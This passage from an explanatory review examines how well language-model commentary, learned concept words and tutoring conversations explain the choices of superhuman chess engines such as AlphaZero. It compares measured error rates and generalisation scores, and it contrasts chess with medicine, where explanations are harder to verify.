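It is also unclear whether GPT-4o needed Leela's activations to write the comments. Kim and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce Stockfish 8's scores, and they accept that the original formulas would be more accurate. The formulas might have guided GPT-4o just as well. Vectors would be more valuable for concepts that nobody can write as a formula, but GPT-4o would then have no name for the concept to use in its comment.

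### Whether an explanation is true

Readers can miss errors in a fluent comment. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that an automatic judge designed by Kim and colleagues rated 4.9 out of 5, although two of its three main claims contained errors. The paper's own method splits a comment into small claims and checks them with chess software. For 37. Qc1, the software could confirm that the queen can later reach c4, but not that White's purpose is to regroup. The method leaves such strategic claims out of its error count.

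GPT-5.4 made errors in 22.0% of the claims that the researchers could check when it had no chess software, and in 9.2% when it could use the software while writing. But its comments covered only 44% of the ideas that expert annotators had considered important in both cases, so access to correct facts didn't help it decide which ones mattered. Other models gained more. Claude Opus 4.7's coverage rose from 45% to 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, at 61%.

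Press and Golubev score how well an explanation applies to new positions. They convert the explanation into a rule and test it on eight positions that follow the better move, eight that follow the worse one, and eight near misses, in which a good line goes wrong. The score is the lowest of the three success rates. With the language model Fable 5, their BinProp method scored 0.296 and Kim and colleagues' concept-guided commentary scored 0.051.

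This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison between explanations that use a network's activations and explanations that don't, and those that don't did better. But the two methods also differ in other ways. BinProp produces rules from the start and refines them on 200,000 positions, while the commentary is ordinary prose that a language model had to translate into rules before the test. The commentary also used only familiar concepts, so the comparison didn't cover unnamed concepts like AlphaZero's.

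Neither score is high, given that a rule that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35. Real rules tend to give the same answer for similar boards, which lowers their scores, but most of the explanations evidently didn't apply well even to closely related positions. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with ones the same models wrote directly, and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference.

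These checks compare explanations with the board or with an engine's evaluations. As Press and Golubev acknowledge, an explanation could pass all of them without being the reason the network chose the move. A player who only wants to improve may not care, because a sound reason for 37. Qc1 is useful even if AlphaZero chose the move for a different one. The difference matters more to someone who wants to learn something from AlphaZero that humans don't already know, since a language model can probably justify almost any good move with familiar human ideas.

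### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar words can hide differences between human and machine concepts. If researchers find something like "space" in AlphaZero and call it space, people will assume that it matches their own idea, while a new word would remind them that it may not. The two ideas may well differ, since one grandmaster rejected a pawn advance that AlphaZero chose to gain space.

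Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need short words to combine ideas easily, as "house" combines into "courthouse" and "houseboat". This is their reply to the objection that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well. They accept that having a name for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

One proposal is to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples are pairs of answers, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. In a first trial, researchers trained a word on the answers that Google's model Gemma had rated highest. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

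In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked the model what its new words meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. For seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, the new words produced 92% of the intended change on average, and the model's longer descriptions produced 83%. This is a better check than asking people whether a description sounds right, because it tests the description on the model that gave it.

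However, a description that works for a machine may mean nothing to a person. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers, though few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word had a similar effect on another model, Gemini.

People already had most of the concepts in these experiments, with exceptions such as Gemma's own concept of a good answer. The researchers didn't try the method on chess, and they couldn't have applied it directly to AlphaZero, which has no vocabulary. A language model that also played superhuman chess could learn a word for the idea behind 37. Qc1 from pairs of chosen and rejected lines. A player could then ask the model which other positions call for the same idea, and test the model's description of the idea by checking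 whether people who read it find the right moves.

### A tutor that asks questions

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes teaching conversations in which the model would keep track of what the student understands. If a chess player were comfortable with sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvres, for example, the model might choose puzzles to suit. Unlike a fixed explanation, a tutor could check whether the student had understood the plan behind 37. Qc1 or only remembered the queen move. It could ask what the student would play if Black had another piece defending c6.

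This proposal has no experimental results, and its authors expect it to be hard to evaluate. The student's answers shape the lesson, so different students get different lessons, and researchers can't easily tell which part helped. A conversation may also miss important parts of what the model has learned, and it depends on the model cooperating. The authors therefore recommend examining a network directly when safety depends on the result.

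*AI Finds A Way* (2026) is optimistic that people will learn faster from superhuman models now that models can explain their reasoning in English. For chess, this depends on how accurate the explanations are. A tutor with GPT-5.4's error rate would get about one in eleven checkable claims wrong, even with the help of chess software. A beginner would have trouble noticing these mistakes, but a grandmaster with an engine could catch many of them.

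### What makes games a favourable case

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because knowledge is much easier to verify there than in science or medicine. The rules are fixed and the board shows the whole situation. Every game has a clear result, and an engine can play out both 37. Qc1 and the rook capture many times from exactly the same position, at almost no cost. (KataGo's blind spot for encircled groups shows that an engine can still be wrong.)

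A doctor has none of these advantages. The patient's records leave out much that matters, a treatment's result may take years to appear, and nobody can give the same patient two treatments from the same starting point. Scientists can often repeat an experiment, but this may take months, and they are usually trying to discover the rules of the system they study.

Explanations are much more accurate when they can be checked easily. Hebbar and colleagues scored comments from 0 to 100 on how well they identified bad moves, penalising both missed mistakes and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without chess software and 97.6 with it. Errors of this kind would be much harder to find and correct in a field without anything like a chess engine.

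Schut and colleagues could teach without words because chess players can see an idea in a line of moves. Experts in medicine and science have a rich shared vocabulary, but ten patient records grouped by a concept vector might differ in hundreds of ways, and a doctor would have no quick way to test a guess about what they had in common. A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee agreement either. Kim and colleagues' five raters agreed moderately well on whether a chess comment was correct, but much less on whether it was complete.

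Easy checking also weakens the case for looking inside a network in chess and Go, because players can learn a great deal by running an engine on one position after another. In medicine, where people can't try out alternatives so freely, studying a network's activations might add more to what experts can learn from its outputs. But it would also be harder to confirm that a concept found in the activations was real.
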